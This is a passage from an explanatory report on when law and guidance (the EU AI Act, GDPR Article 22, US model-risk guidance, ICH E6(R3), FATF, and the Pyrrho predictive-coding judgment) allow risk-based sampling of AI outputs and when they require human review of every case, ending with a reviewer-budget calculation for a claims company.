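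An expected-loss rule seems compatible with Article 14 if reviewers have those powers. A buyer should still check the instructions from the provider (the firm that develops the system or puts it on the market), because the provider must build in the oversight measures or identify those the buyer should adopt.

The European Commission's *Article 9* page sets out the provider's duty to manage risks to health, safety and fundamental rights throughout the system's life. The risk that remains from each hazard, and from the system overall, must be "judged to be acceptable". The provider must also test the system against metrics and probabilistic thresholds defined beforehand. A limit on accepted loss fits these requirements well, but a single limit on the daily total doesn't, because the total can be low even when the risk from one hazard is unacceptable.

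As of December 2026, neither article applies to high-risk systems. The amending regulation, published on EUR-Lex, postponed the duties to 2 December 2027 for the listed uses and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products under EU safety rules. If a system is already in use by the relevant date, the duties generally apply only once its design changes significantly. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case. A company that often replaces its model shouldn't count on the exemption, since a new model might be a significant change.

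US bank regulators also favour checking models in proportion to their risk. In April 2026 the Federal Reserve, the OCC and one other agency replaced their 2011 guidance on model risk. Under the new version, a bank tests and monitors a model more rigorously if its purpose is important or much of the business depends on it. For an immaterial model, it may be enough to list it and watch for changes. The OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026) describes this as a "risk-based approach". The guidance also covers back-testing, and the agencies expect banks to consider recalibrating or rebuilding a model whose results differ meaningfully from expectations.

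A bank can't rely on this guidance alone to justify leaving a language model's letters unreviewed, because the guidance excludes generative and agentic AI, isn't enforceable, and is aimed mainly at banks with more than $30 billion in assets. It would probably cover an ordinary statistical model that estimates which letters are wrong, but it wouldn't cover multiplying those estimates by cost, because its definition of a model excludes simple arithmetic. KPMG (2026) reported in April that the agencies planned to request information about AI models, including generative and agentic ones.

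In medical research, the international guideline on good clinical practice, ICH E6(R3), finalised in January 2025, supports the kind of monitoring that ADAMON tested. Sponsors choose the amount and type of monitoring according to the risks to participants and to the reliability of the results. Whatever the level of monitoring, participants must still give informed consent, and investigators must generally report serious complications to the sponsor immediately.

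The Financial Action Task Force (FATF), which sets international standards against money laundering, makes a risk-based approach its first recommendation. Banks check high-risk customers more thoroughly and may use simpler checks where the risk is low. A bank can use a ranking to decide which alerts to investigate first, but it must report any transaction it suspects involves the proceeds of crime, however small the amount. National laws put these standards into effect, so the details differ between countries.

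A 2016 English judgment, Pyrrho Investments v MWB Property, concerns a problem closer to choosing which outputs people review. The dispute was over payments by a company's directors and was worth tens of millions of pounds. The parties had to search 17.6 million electronic documents, or 3.1 million after software removed duplicates. Reading those at one minute each would have taken more than 50,000 hours. The parties asked the High Court to approve *predictive coding*, in which a lawyer labels a sample of documents and software uses the labels to score the rest for relevance. People then check further samples and correct the software until its error rate is within an agreed limit.

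The court approved the software's use, partly because it had no evidence that the software was less accurate than people reading everything. It also thought that applying one senior lawyer's judgement throughout might be more consistent than using many junior readers, and that full manual review would be unreasonably expensive when a cheaper method was available. However, both sides had agreed to the method, and the court said that other cases would depend on their own circumstances. The ruling also concerned finding relevant documents, not preventing losses from wrong ones. It therefore supports the idea that careful work doesn't always require a person to read everything, but it doesn't protect a company that sends out a wrong letter.

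### Rules that require a person in every case

Article 14 has a stricter rule for remote biometric identification, such as matching a face on a camera to a name in a database. The organisation using the system may not act on a match until at least two competent people have separately verified it, even if the match has a high confidence score. This duty does not apply to law enforcement, migration, border control or asylum where EU or national law treats two checks as disproportionate. According to the Act's explanatory text, reproduced by Mishcon de Reya, the two people may come from different organisations and may include the system's operator. Like the other duties for listed uses, the rule takes effect in December 2027.

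Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, already gives people a right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. EDRi (2026), a network of digital-rights groups, reads this as a prohibition with limited exceptions. The exceptions cover decisions that are necessary for a contract, authorised by law or based on the person's explicit consent. A company relying on the contract or consent exception must let the person ask for human intervention and contest the decision.

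If the claims company serves people in the EU, it has to apply this test to each decision. A routine acknowledgement probably has no significant effect, but a refusal to pay for someone's house repairs probably does. A low error probability doesn't make an unreviewed refusal lawful, so the company needs a valid exception or a hard gate. Quick approval by a person isn't enough either. European data protection authorities expect the reviewer to consider the decision properly and have the authority to change it, so an approval habit like the one among Claude Code's users would be hard to defend.

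The European Commission has proposed changing the article from a right not to be subject to automated decisions into a provision setting out when they are allowed, according to the law firm Addleshaw Goddard. An early compromise text among member states appeared to drop this change, according to EDRi's *Assessment of the first draft* (2026). On 21 October, the Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026) announced the member states' negotiating position on the wider package. Talks begin only once the European Parliament has its own position, according to The Brussels Times' *New EU data rules promise simpler compliance but raise privacy concerns*. The package was still a proposal on 10 November, according to Lewis Silkin's *Digital Rulebook* (2026), so companies should plan around the existing article.

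| Rule | Where an organisation can choose by risk | Where every case needs attention |
|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Articles 9 and 14 | Oversight of most high-risk systems, from December 2027 or August 2028 | Two people for each remote biometric match, with exceptions |
| GDPR, Article 22 | Decisions without significant effects | A person or a valid exception for each significant decision |
| US guidance on model risk | How rigorously to test and monitor a model | None |
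| ICH E6(R3) | How closely to monitor a trial | Consent and serious complications |
| FATF standards | How thoroughly to check customers | Suspicious transactions of any size |
| Pyrrho judgment | Document review, where proportionate in cost | None |

Legally required reviews use the same staff as other reviews. If 20 routine refusals a day need human review, the five reviewers have 130 reviews left for the outputs with the highest expected loss. Another 20 class C outputs then go out unread, with a combined expected loss of £400. A company can avoid this by budgeting separately for the legally required reviews and for customers who use their right to request human review.
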